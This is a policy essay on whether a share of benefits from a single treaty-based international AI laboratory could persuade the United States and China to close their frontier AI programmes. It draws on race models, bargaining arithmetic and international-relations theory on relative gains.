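# Whether a share in the benefits of a single international AI laboratory could persuade the United States and China

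## What a single international AI laboratory would offer states and ask of them

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several researchers have proposed that states move this work into one laboratory under an international treaty (a sole international laboratory). Member states would ban the most advanced AI development outside the laboratory, the laboratory would do this work for all of them, and each member would receive part of the benefits.

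Any such treaty would depend above all on the United States and China, the two states with a realistic chance of building the most advanced AI systems first. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, the Chinese share at 15 per cent and the European Union's at about 5 per cent. Each of the two leading powers has a national frontier programme, meaning its whole effort, public or private, to build the most capable AI. If either kept its programme going, the laboratory would be competing with it instead of being the only developer. So the treaty has to make stopping worthwhile for both, and a share of the benefits is an obvious way to try.

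### The MAGIC proposal

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a strict early version of the idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and would work in a highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore.

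The ban would work by limiting computing power. Developers make an AI model by running an enormous calculation, called a training run, on specialised chips. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 basic arithmetic operations per run, a figure based on the models of 2023. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse anything larger and would check one another's enforcement. They would also stop exporting AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed outside or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those for reading medical scans or detecting fraud, would remain legal. Members would also have to accept a lower limit over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

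In return the members would share the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific breakthroughs to come first, like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A new cure costs little or nothing to pass on to one more country, so the consortium could give it to every member. General-purpose systems would follow only once the researchers judged them safe enough, and large profits only after members put those systems to work in their economies. If the researchers could not prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait. A state weighing the offer would have to close its own programme at the start, yet might see no money from general-purpose AI for many years, or ever.

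Hausenloy and colleagues call inclusive membership a "core incentive" for states, and they are thinking of countries that a technology race would otherwise leave out. These countries would gain some influence over AI and a share in its benefits. Developing countries in particular can do little on their own to restrain powerful foreign companies, and they may suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous systems. For security reasons, however, many members might take part in the ban and receive the products without ever seeing the most advanced research.

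The paper gives states at the front of the race much less reason to join. It mentions the United States and China as possible champions of the project and points to greater global safety, which every state would enjoy. It doesn't address political feasibility, except to suggest that national bans in the United States and a few other countries could grow into a treaty. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had also suggested that joint development, or wider access to advanced AI, might draw states into a system of international rules, but called the idea speculative. It added that the geopolitical gains from rapid AI development may make states unwilling to regulate it at all.

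The idea is still under discussion, though Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, now emphasises a ban instead. In September 2026 Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* called for governments to prohibit superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, throughout the world. A month later The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had described to staff three proposals for developing AI safely. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, by 龙玥 (Long Yue), gives more detail. One proposal was a body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which would in effect merge the main AI companies or pool their output and supply new models to cooperating countries. Altman himself leaned towards an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would enforce safety standards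 and leave the companies separate.

### What the laboratory could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that states or companies could share. The first is the resources used to build AI: computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. The second is access to finished systems, through applications, open-source release, or an interface that lets a customer's software use a model running on someone else's computers. The third is money, through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or payments from a global fund.

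A single laboratory could share only limited development resources with member states, because the treaty is meant to keep them from using those resources for advanced training. The MAGIC paper suggests, at most, a possible "compute bank", a central store of computing power that outsiders could use remotely under supervision.

Access is easier to grant and to withdraw. On 2 June 2026 the American company Anthropic opened Claude Mythos 5, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, to European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO. Ten days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national (Uppsala University, 2026). The department's stated reason proved overstated, and Washington lifted the order on 1 July. A treaty could forbid such a reversal, but whoever held the computers would still be physically able to switch off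 access. Dennis and colleagues warn that a state which plans around promised benefits may end up more vulnerable than before if they stop.

Member states would receive money as a dividend, a share of the sole laboratory's income. The MAGIC paper promises "equitable" distribution but gives no formula. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note from a research group, gives one. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and contribute a matching share of the capital. Eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would hold 15 per cent between them, and later entrants, including companies, could buy a further 23 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent would go to all countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, half of it split equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified,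 the equal half would come to about 0.026 per cent each. China could buy in later but would get no founding share, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse.

Whether a transfer shifts power matters at least as much as what is transferred. Benefit sharing means giving other states money, access or products derived from AI without greatly changing who holds power. A yearly dividend normally counts as benefit sharing, as does a new malaria drug.

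Power-sharing means giving other states technology, military capability or decision rights that change the balance of power. Examples include an unrestricted copy of the laboratory's best model and a veto over how the laboratory uses that model.

The line between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurry, because a very large, irrevocable dividend would pay for a great many weapons. Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" more broadly, for any effort to support or speed up international access to AI's benefits, which includes some transfers of technology that could shift power. They recognize the danger in those transfers. In some models of AI competition, sharing technology brings a lagging state close enough to the leaders that it joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

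### What joining costs different states

A leading power would have to halt its companies' most advanced AI work, and the companies would lose the income they expected from it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that AI executives take much of their pay in equity, and that the entire stock market could suffer if companies failed to capture the value of frontier AI. The same paper says that a joint project with friendly states alone would require Washington to share decisions, access and benefits, and would raise security concerns. Admitting China as well would presumably make each of these harder to accept.

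Leading powers could also lose standing by joining. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single signatory. Most countries already live alongside more powerful actors, but the United States would be helping to create an institution that might outrank it. The United States and China would also each give up the chance to reach the most advanced AI before the other. Financial accounts don't show the value of that chance, which is one reason it is so hard to estimate what a leading power would want in return for its consent.

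All other states count as weaker states for this purpose, but they differ enormously. The stronger ones are middle powers, which have wealth, talent, energy or a place in the chip supply chain but little chance of leading in AI. By joining a sole laboratory, they would mainly give up the option of building frontier AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges a group of "bridge powers" to do this, and cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The whole European Union has only 5 per cent of the world's computing capacity, so such a programme might not get very far, but it has some value as a threat. Forethought lists a rival programme, along with a refusal to supply chipmaking equipment, among the means by which such countries could press the United States into a joint project. A middle power that joins would give up some of this leverage.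 In exchange, it could get a treaty right to AI that it now receives only as long as a foreign government allows it, and since June 2026 Europeans have had reason to value such a right.

A poor state would give up the right to train models that it could not afford to train anyway. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for the computing power behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since superseded. The state would also take on some inspection and enforcement duties and lose the freedom to build advanced AI in the distant future. Refusing could easily leave it worse off, since under MAGIC's rules outsiders would face export controls on AI chips. The gains from joining are real but smaller than they look. Only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and free access to the world's best model does little for a village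 without reliable electricity. Poor infrastructure also limits what a government can do with cash, according to Dennis and colleagues.

If the laboratory offered every member one per cent of its income, the United States would have to shut down the leading part of a major industry to receive its share, while Malawi would give up almost nothing that it has or soon expects to have.

### The terms of the bargain

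A state's reservation share is the smallest share of the laboratory's dividend for which it would give up its national programme. For example, suppose a cooperative offers to run the only oven in a town and divide profits of 200,000 a year, on condition that everyone else stops baking for sale. A baker who now earns 40,000 a year and cares only about her own income would refuse anything less than a fifth of the profits, so a fifth is her reservation share. A neighbour who has never sold bread would accept almost any share, because she has no baking income to give up.

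If the cooperative offered this baker 50,000 and her rival 90,000, she would be better off than she is today. She might still refuse if she expected her rival to spend the extra 40,000 on buying up the street. Her worry is about relative gains, meaning what she gains compared with her rival rather than in absolute terms.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds this prospect near the centre of the case for racing, and observes that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI conferred no such advantage. A government that doubts the prospect can treat its AI programme more or less as an industry and ask what it is worth, but a government that believes in it might not accept any amount of money for the programme, because giving it up would mean giving up protection against domination.

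### Three answers

People disagree about whether dividends could persuade the United States and China, largely because they disagree about what the two governments want from AI. If the governments mainly want wealth, dividends could persuade them, provided the single laboratory earned enough to pay them more than their own programmes would. Others think the two governments mainly want security and rank, in which case dividends would persuade only weaker states, which had little prospect of leading in AI anyway.

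Leading powers might be persuaded by control over the laboratory, guarantees against each other, or relief from a danger they both fear, rather than by money. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) supports the last possibility with a game-theoretic model in which halting the development of superintelligence can serve a state's own interest once the feared harm from losing control of the technology exceeds the gain from having it first.

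## The view that a share of the benefits could persuade leading powers

A government that joins the sole laboratory gives up its chance of winning the race for advanced AI, but it also avoids the risk of losing. The case for dividends starts with that risk. Each leading power has good reason to spend heavily and take dangerous shortcuts if the loser gets nothing. Dividends that assured the loser of a good income from AI would make losing less bad, which would give each power less reason to race.

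Dennis and colleagues argue briefly that states leading in AI could commit to sharing part of their windfall profits, along with useful technologies. If other states believed the commitment, they might do better by cutting their own AI investment and collecting their share than by entering a winner-takes-all race they could easily lose.

They would have to believe the promise to share, though, and rich countries have a poor record of keeping such promises. In 2023 only five of 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, exceeded the United Nations' target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. Companies also find such promises hard to keep. OpenAI began with a cap on its investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to a non-profit, but by early 2025 the press was reporting that it planned to abandon this arrangement. The Windfall Clause, a proposal from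 2019, is meant to avoid the problem by having AI companies sign away part of any enormous profits before they earn them.

Two governments could do something similar. While neither knows who will win, a promise to share the benefits insures both against losing. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it would be giving up benefits for insurance it no longer needs. A single laboratory looks better in this respect because there would be no winner to break the promise.

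### A certain share against a chance of everything

Suppose two evenly matched states race for a prize that only one can win. A guaranteed half of the prize is worth as much, on average, as an even chance of the whole. Most people would prefer the guaranteed half, because the first half of a fortune improves a person's life more than the second. If both governments think the same way, each would accept somewhat less than half, which leaves a share for the other members.

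How much less depends on the size of the prize. Let a state's income today be 1, and let AI add an amount G to the income of whoever wins. The state has an even chance of winning and stays at 1 if it loses. If it joins the laboratory, it receives a certain share s of G. Economists often assume that every doubling of income is worth the same to its owner, whether from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. On that assumption the gamble is worth as much to the state as a certain income of √(1 + G), so its reservation share is

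s = (√(1 + G) − 1) / G

| Gain from AI, as a multiple of present income (G) | Reservation share (s) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 99 | 9% |
| 9,999 | 1% |

The argument from very large total gains is that if AI makes the world rich enough, a modest fraction of the gain covers almost everything a state could want to buy. The two states would together want nearly 98 per cent of the gain if AI raised the winner's income by a tenth, but 18 per cent would satisfy both if it raised that income a hundredfold.

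It is unclear whether the gains will be anywhere near that large. Dennis and colleagues cite some economists who expect AI to raise productivity only modestly, and others who think it worth planning for automation that produces significant growth within a decade. The first group expects far less than a hundredfold rise in income. If the gains are modest, a leading power would want a share roughly in line with its chance of winning, and the argument would be much weaker.

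The view also assumes that governments, like households, eventually have all they want. That seems reasonable for hospitals, pensions and housing, but much less so for armed forces, whose value depends on what the rival has.

The reservation share also depends on the assumption that the loser stays at its present income. If defeat would instead cut the state's income to a tenth of its present level, then with G at 99 its reservation share falls from 9 per cent to about 2. A government that fears losing should therefore accept a smaller share, provided it believes that joining the laboratory removes the danger. If it expects its rival to dominate it through the laboratory, it has no reason to accept less.

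A joint project would also save money, because two separate programmes make many of the same discoveries twice. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal under which only the leading state does research and passes some of its results to the other. Both states' knowledge can be expected to grow as fast as before, for one research budget instead of two, and the receiving state doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes. Closing one programme would also reduce the risk of accidents. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of a serious accident every year, the annual chance of at least one would fall from 19 per cent to 10.

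The financial saving matters most if AI turns out to be an ordinary industry with large research bills. If AI multiplied national income a hundredfold, those bills would hardly matter. The argument from saved costs and the argument from enormous gains are therefore strong in different futures, and adding them together at full strength would be a mistake.

### Whom the argument was written for

Dennis and colleagues argue that "non-frontier states" might stop racing in return for a share of the benefits. As of January 2025, they counted mainly the United States and China as frontier states, and noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up. The United States and China would therefore provide the benefits rather than receive them, and the recipients would have at most a small chance of taking the lead.

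The same is true of an idea that Dennis and colleagues take from Cullen O'Keefe. It is an American-led agreement in the spirit of Atoms for Peace, the Cold War scheme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to developing AI safely and would keep dangerous models away from non-members. The benefits would be a reason to join the American coalition.

In one passage, Dennis and colleagues discuss sharing benefits with rivals. If the United States used its lead and its hold on the supply chain to become extremely dominant, it might consider offering competitor states some restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. By that point, however, a rival would have little chance of winning left to give up in return. Dennis and colleagues add that any programme aimed at competitors would face greater political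 and security obstacles than other kinds of sharing.

The argument still applies to a leading power, since the arithmetic does not depend on which state is involved, but a leading power requires a much larger share. With G still at 99, a middle power with a 2 per cent chance of winning has a reservation share of about 0.1 per cent. A leading power with an even chance has a reservation share of 9 per cent, some ninety times as much. A total share that would easily persuade every middle power in the race may therefore fall far short of persuading one leading power.

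### What a dividend does to a race

Formal models can test the claim that sharing benefits makes a race less intense. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

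A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning in that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because its AI would work with only that probability. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when

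s = Δ / e

and this is the most safety the leader can afford, up to the maximum of 1. Any more and the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. A large lead makes the race safer, and strong enmity makes it more dangerous.

The model contains no payments, but a dividend would lower enmity, e. Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. The leader's safety is then 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75 per cent. Now suppose each side commits to paying the other a fifth of the value of a win if it wins. The value of winning falls from 1 to 0.8, and the value of losing rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Losing is now half as good as winning, so enmity on the model's scale falls to 0.5. The leader's safety rises to 0.4, and the risk of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

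Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects, but sharing useful technology also brings the runner-up closer to the leader. Suppose it lowers enmity to 0.5, as the money did, but cuts the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1. Safety is then 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent, which is worse than if nothing had been shared. The transfer would reduce the risk only if the advantage stayed above 0.125. Sharing money does not change the leader's advantage, at least until the recipient spends it on chips and researchers, and the treaty for a sole laboratory would forbid the recipient to use those for frontier training.

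Merging teams also reduces the risk. In a version of the model where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, five teams at full enmity face an 80 per cent risk of disaster if the maximum capability is 1. Two teams face a 50 per cent risk, which falls to zero if their enmity is halved. A single project has no rivals, so competition gives it no reason to neglect safety.

These results support half of the case for dividends, because a credible share makes a race less reckless. But no team in the model can stay out of the race, so the model can't show whether a share would persuade a government to close its programme. A payment that cut the risk from 75 to 60 per cent would be worth having, but Washington and Beijing would still be racing. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Governments that felt this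 way would need a far larger payment, if any payment could work.

Negotiating the shares could itself affect the danger, because a treaty that paid states according to their strength would push each of them to reveal its capabilities. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race is always safest when no one knows anyone's capabilities, including their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a more mixed result. When states can see one another's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and ease off, while others discover that they are close and cut safety sharply to win. On balance, openness is safer than each state knowing only its own strength, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly raises the chance of victory. If the United States and China are close and expect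 that kind of race, disclosing capabilities before a deal could increase the danger.

### When shared technology draws a laggard in

The race in *Racing to the Precipice* ends after a single move. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), the race can last many rounds. Each of two states has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, and in every round a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or, from level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and runs no risk.

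The winner scores 0, the loser scores −e, and both score −1 after a disaster. Since e is below 1, each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster. The two states would be better off if both waited until level 3, but a state that waits may lose to one that doesn't.

The effect of the laggard catching up depends on how hostile the states are. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology barely works, the laggard holds back while it is behind, because deploying would risk a disaster for too small a chance of victory. Once it catches up, its technology is good enough to win and safe enough to try, so it deploys too, and the shared risk rises. Dennis and colleagues base their warning about shared technology on this model.

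When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the result reverses. The laggard deploys its best version before it understands it, because it sees no other way to win. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a technology it understands better, which lowers the shared risk. Helping China catch up could therefore make a very hostile race safer, although few American politicians would want to advocate it publicly. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading the result as general advice and suggest that reducing enmity may be the better course.

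Even sharing knowledge about safety can increase the danger. In one of their numerical examples, enmity is low, at 0.3, and one state leads the other. Both states deploy the most powerful version available at every stage if each attempt carries a risk of disaster below about 17 per cent. Between roughly 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent the leader does too. If the leader shares a safety technique that cuts the risk from 21 per cent to 16, each attempt becomes safer, but both states now deploy instead of waiting, and the overall chance of disaster rises.

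Lowering enmity, by contrast, either reduces the overall risk or leaves it unchanged, assuming, as Stafford and colleagues do, that the two states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour open to them. This is a reason to use money rather than technology to calm a race, but only to the extent that money can make up for what the loser fears. The model does not estimate that extent.

### Paying a rival to stop

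*The IAEA Solution*, also a preliminary draft, comes closest to addressing whether a state would sell its programme. In its model, a leading state and a lagging state decide in each round whether to pay for research. Discoveries arrive at random and bring in some income. One discovery, which nobody can identify in advance, will be a transformative breakthrough that ends the race and leaves the winner with a lasting benefit and the loser with a lasting loss. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both states.

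Stafford and Trager first examine a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares technology. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard goes back to racing, and if the leader finds out that the laggard has secretly resumed its research, the sharing ends.

Whether the deal is possible often depends on the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard. In one example, both accept only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. When it is one behind, the laggard refuses because its chance of winning is too good. When it is three or more behind, it would accept, but the leader no longer feels threatened enough to share. In other cases, where each discovery brings little income or accidents do enough damage, a laggard that is far behind gives up with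 or without a deal.

Stafford and Trager then reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 and hold everything else constant. The laggard becomes willing to stop at any distance, but the leader becomes unwilling to share at any distance, because it too has less to fear from an open race. This complicates the argument that reducing the penalty for losing ends races. A leading power might agree to share because it fears losing, then find that the promise of a share has removed much of that fear.

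A deal in which the leader pays the laggard to pause its research may also collapse before it starts. The gap between them would grow with every discovery until the laggard could no longer restart in earnest, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. Expecting this, the laggard would resume its research shortly before that point. The leader, expecting that in turn, would stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the start of the deal. A single large payment at the outset would not solve the problem, because the laggard could take the money and continue its research.

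Payments sometimes work. If discoveries come slowly, the leader may keep paying for so long that the laggard is happy to take the money. Stafford and Trager find cases in which a payment works and a technology deal doesn't. Payments are least effective when ordinary advances come quickly and the transformative one is still a long way off.

Whether money or technology is better to share thus depends on the model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, money is safer because it doesn't help the runner-up catch up. In *The IAEA Solution*, sharing money can fail for the same reason, because a laggard that falls steadily further behind loses its means of making the leader pay.

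Under a sole laboratory, the United States and China would both stop developing frontier AI themselves, which would put each somewhat in the position of the laggard that depends on payments. After ten years, their best researchers would have joined the laboratory or changed careers, and both countries' knowledge of frontier methods would be out of date. Anyone who controlled the laboratory could then reduce the dividend with much less fear that either country would leave and restart its own development.

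The comparison is inexact because a paid laggard depends on an adversary, whereas a member of the laboratory owns part of the body that pays it. Negotiators could also close the national programmes in stages, leaving the computing centres intact for a time so that each stage could be reversed. Or the members could deposit valuable assets with a neutral party and lose them if they broke the agreement. The more easily a leading power can restart its programme, the safer its dividend. But the other members then have to worry that it will restart for reasons unrelated to the dividend, and inspectors have to watch idle computing centres indefinitely.

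Cheating is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. In an extension of the technology deal, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader can detect it only if an accident reveals it. The deal still survives for some parameter values, because secret research costs money and risks accidents, while an honest laggard keeps receiving discoveries for free. The deal is most likely to survive when the great breakthrough is far off. A government that thought the breakthrough was two years away would have much more to gain from cheating.

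### The incentive to race for a better price

If a state's share of the benefits depends on how much it gives up, a government that expects a treaty has a reason to expand its AI programme first, so the offer could speed up the programmes it was supposed to end.

In the example in *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard three discoveries behind gets no deal, but one two discoveries behind does. A laggard that is three behind is therefore tempted to speed up, since one more discovery before the talks begin would gain it the whole value of the agreement. The leader is tempted to stretch its lead from two discoveries to three so that it gives up nothing. Stafford and Trager take the starting gap as given, so neither side in their model speeds up for this reason, but a real government could.

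Basing each state's share on its computing capacity at a past date, such as the first of January of the previous year, would keep states from earning a larger dividend by building more, but it would work better against weaker states, whose consent matters least, than against leading powers. A state's reservation share, the smallest share it would accept, depends on its prospects when it signs, whatever baseline the treaty uses. A leading power that had developed a much better model since the baseline date could refuse the old terms, and the other members would have to choose between paying it more and having no sole laboratory. A weaker state that tried the same thing would have far less to threaten them with.

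Shares based on population would be almost impossible to manipulate, but they would give the United States about 4 per cent of the income, far below its share of the world's AI computing capacity. Such a formula can work for the part of the dividend that goes to everyone, but it is unlikely to persuade the United States to join.

The two leading powers may already be going as fast as they can, in which case the promise of a dividend can't make them go much faster. It might still lead a middle power with no serious frontier programme to start one in order to be paid for closing it. The cost of a convincing programme would discourage most such attempts, as long as the reward stayed small.

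Negotiators could ask both leading powers to freeze their largest training runs during the talks, and could reduce the founding shares on offer with every month of delay. A government that delayed would then lose part of its dividend, and the freeze would stop it from using the time to improve its position. Both governments would have to accept the freeze before either received any money.

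## The view that leaders seek security and rank, so benefits win over only weaker states

A founding share that shrinks every month puts pressure only on a government that wants the money. Some writers on AI and security doubt that the United States or China wants it enough to join. They think both governments pursue advanced AI mainly for security and rank, which a dividend can't easily replace.

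1. Leading powers value advanced AI chiefly for the military and political power it would bring.
2. Such power is relative, so an equal gain for a rival cancels it.
3. A state can turn money into power, so leading powers will also fight over how the laboratory divides its income.
4. Weaker states have little prospect of building frontier AI, so they give up little by joining.

Conclusion: no dividend that the laboratory could afford would replace a leading power's national programme, while weaker states would accept a small one.

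An extra missile adds little security if the rival builds one too, and rank is even harder to share, because only one state can be first. Weaker states may care about security as much as the leading powers do, but they can't get it by staying outside the laboratory and building frontier AI themselves.

It is hard to check what leaders value, because their official statements are imperfect evidence. A minister who wants a larger budget, for example, has good reason to mention national security. Rivalry does shape the public debate in the United States. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which objects that a unilateral moratorium would delay innovation and "hand an enormous advantage to China". A share of the laboratory's benefits might compensate the United States for the delay, but it would not reduce China's advantage.

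### Who gains more

Realist scholars of international relations have argued for decades that states worry about relative power because no higher government protects them, a condition realists call anarchy. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states offered a joint gain ask who will gain more, because a partner could later use its larger gain against them.

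Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, directed this argument at liberal institutionalists, who believed that international institutions could help states cooperate despite anarchy and who worried mainly about cheating. Grieco replied that a state may refuse even a deal that everyone will honour if its partner would gain more from it. Inspectors who caught every secret training run would therefore solve only part of the problem.

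Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is the value of a deal to a state, V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds a gap between them. Grieco expected k to be small between close allies and large between enemies. If a state accepts any deal with a U of at least zero, it accepts when

V / W ≥ k / (1 + k)

A state with k = 1 accepts a deal only if it gains at least half as much as its partner, and a state with k = 9 only if it gains at least nine-tenths as much. A state accepts equal gains at any k.

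Suppose a national programme is worth 60 to the United States and 30 to China, and the laboratory would give them benefits worth 160 in total.

| How much each state minds a gap (k) | American dividends that both states would accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 to 130 |
| 1 | 83 to 107 |
| 9 | 93 to 97 |

A concern for relative gains can leave very little room for an agreement, though it doesn't by itself rule one out. An equal split of 80 each would fail even at k = 1, because China would gain 50 and the United States only 20. Suppose Washington thinks its programme is worth 70, while Beijing still thinks it is worth 60. At k = 9 the United States would insist on at least 98, and China would concede at most 97. They would fail to agree even though, on Washington's own figures, a deal would make the two countries better off by 60 in total. Two governments could easily disagree by much more than this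 about the worth of a frontier programme.

Forethought's proposed shares would leave a far wider gap. China would start with slightly under 1 per cent of the equity, including its part of the pool for all countries that stop frontier training, while the United States would start with 52 per cent. Ignoring what each state contributes and gives up, China would refuse at any k above about 0.02.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) goes further than Grieco and treats every division as a contest, since a larger part for one state is a smaller part for another. In 1993, for example, China and India reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed in 1962. Some goodwill followed, but India had still settled for less than it wanted. Such disputes can be harder to settle when a treaty will last for decades. If the laboratory will pay dividends for fifty years, an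 extra percentage point may be worth several years of delay, so both governments have a reason to hold out for it.

### Two rivals among 190 members

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation when only two states are involved, but finds that it matters much less when more states compete.

If two of five equal states make a deal that gains each of them 10, neither gets ahead of the other. But each partner also compares itself with the three states outside the deal, which gain nothing. The other four states therefore gain an average of 2.5, which puts each partner 7.5 ahead of that average. Even a state that cared only about its relative position would have a reason to cooperate.

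Even a laboratory with 190 members may not meet this condition. The United States and China measure themselves mainly against each other, so for this purpose there are still only two competitors. Snidal accepts that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states are the most central. And because a universal laboratory would have no outsiders, its members couldn't use it to get ahead of non-members.

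The example of the five states suggests a club that excludes the main rival. If the United States and Japan share an AI programme, both can get ahead of China. Relative gains are therefore a better argument for an American-led coalition, with China outside or holding a token share, than for a laboratory with both leading powers as founders.

Snidal also argues that a concern for relative gains makes much less difference if the states' absolute gains don't already put them in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer joint cooperation to joint refusal. Two governments that each feared superintelligence enough to halt as long as the other halted would not be in this situation, and might cooperate even as bitter rivals.

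### When a lead becomes dangerous

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces states' concern with relative gains to their circumstances, whereas other theorists had generally assumed that some states simply wanted to do better than others. In his model, states care only about how well they do themselves, but a state that has gained more may be able to use force against the other. When using force would do little harm to the state that uses it, each state has to worry about the other's gains, and cooperation breaks down. When it would do enough harm, neither can exploit a lead in this way, and they can cooperate.

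Suppose two states each hold half of something worth 100, and the winner of a war would take it all. At equal strength, each state can expect 50 from a war, minus its losses from fighting, so neither attacks. If one state's dividend raises its chance of victory to 60 per cent, it can expect 60 minus those losses. It will attack only if the losses would be less than 10. If they would be 40, the other state can ignore the larger dividend.

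War between two nuclear powers could destroy nearly everything both of them have, so by this reasoning the United States and China should be able to tolerate fairly unequal shares of the benefits. An AI system that could disable the other side's nuclear forces would change that conclusion, because the side that had it would be almost certain to win a war and would lose almost nothing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that such a decisive strategic advantage would upend the nuclear balance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it could replace anarchy among states with hierarchy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

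*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out how hard it would be for the leader in AI to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. Many difficult technical conditions would have to hold for the expected harm from retaliation to fall below an unacceptably disastrous level. A strike that destroyed 98 per cent of a force of 500 warheads would still leave ten. Foreign governments might be extremely concerned anyway, and a government that expects AI to neutralise its nuclear weapons will not want a rival to earn more, even if that expectation is wrong.

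Fear of this kind could also be a reason to avoid a race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but the paper argues that they also make a race extremely dangerous, because it would increase the risks of a war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. A government that agreed might join a laboratory even if its share of the benefits were small, because its reason for joining would be safety.

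A country that is behind in the AI race might also be able to stop the leader from winning. *IAPS's Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the steps of an argument known as mutual assured AI malfunction. In this argument, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, so it threatens or carries out sabotage, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. If every step held, neither country could win the race outright, and income from AI would matter more in their decisions. But a government would have to be very confident that it could sabotage its rival's programme before relying on this strategy.

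### A model of the race without a treaty

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, AI Scenarios, 2025) describes in detail what leading powers would do if they put security first. It assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development, and it concentrates on futures in which progress is rapid. In these futures, AI systems automate the main bottlenecks in AI research, so the country with the best systems improves them fastest and its lead grows. This eventually gives it a lead in every kind of military technology that matters.

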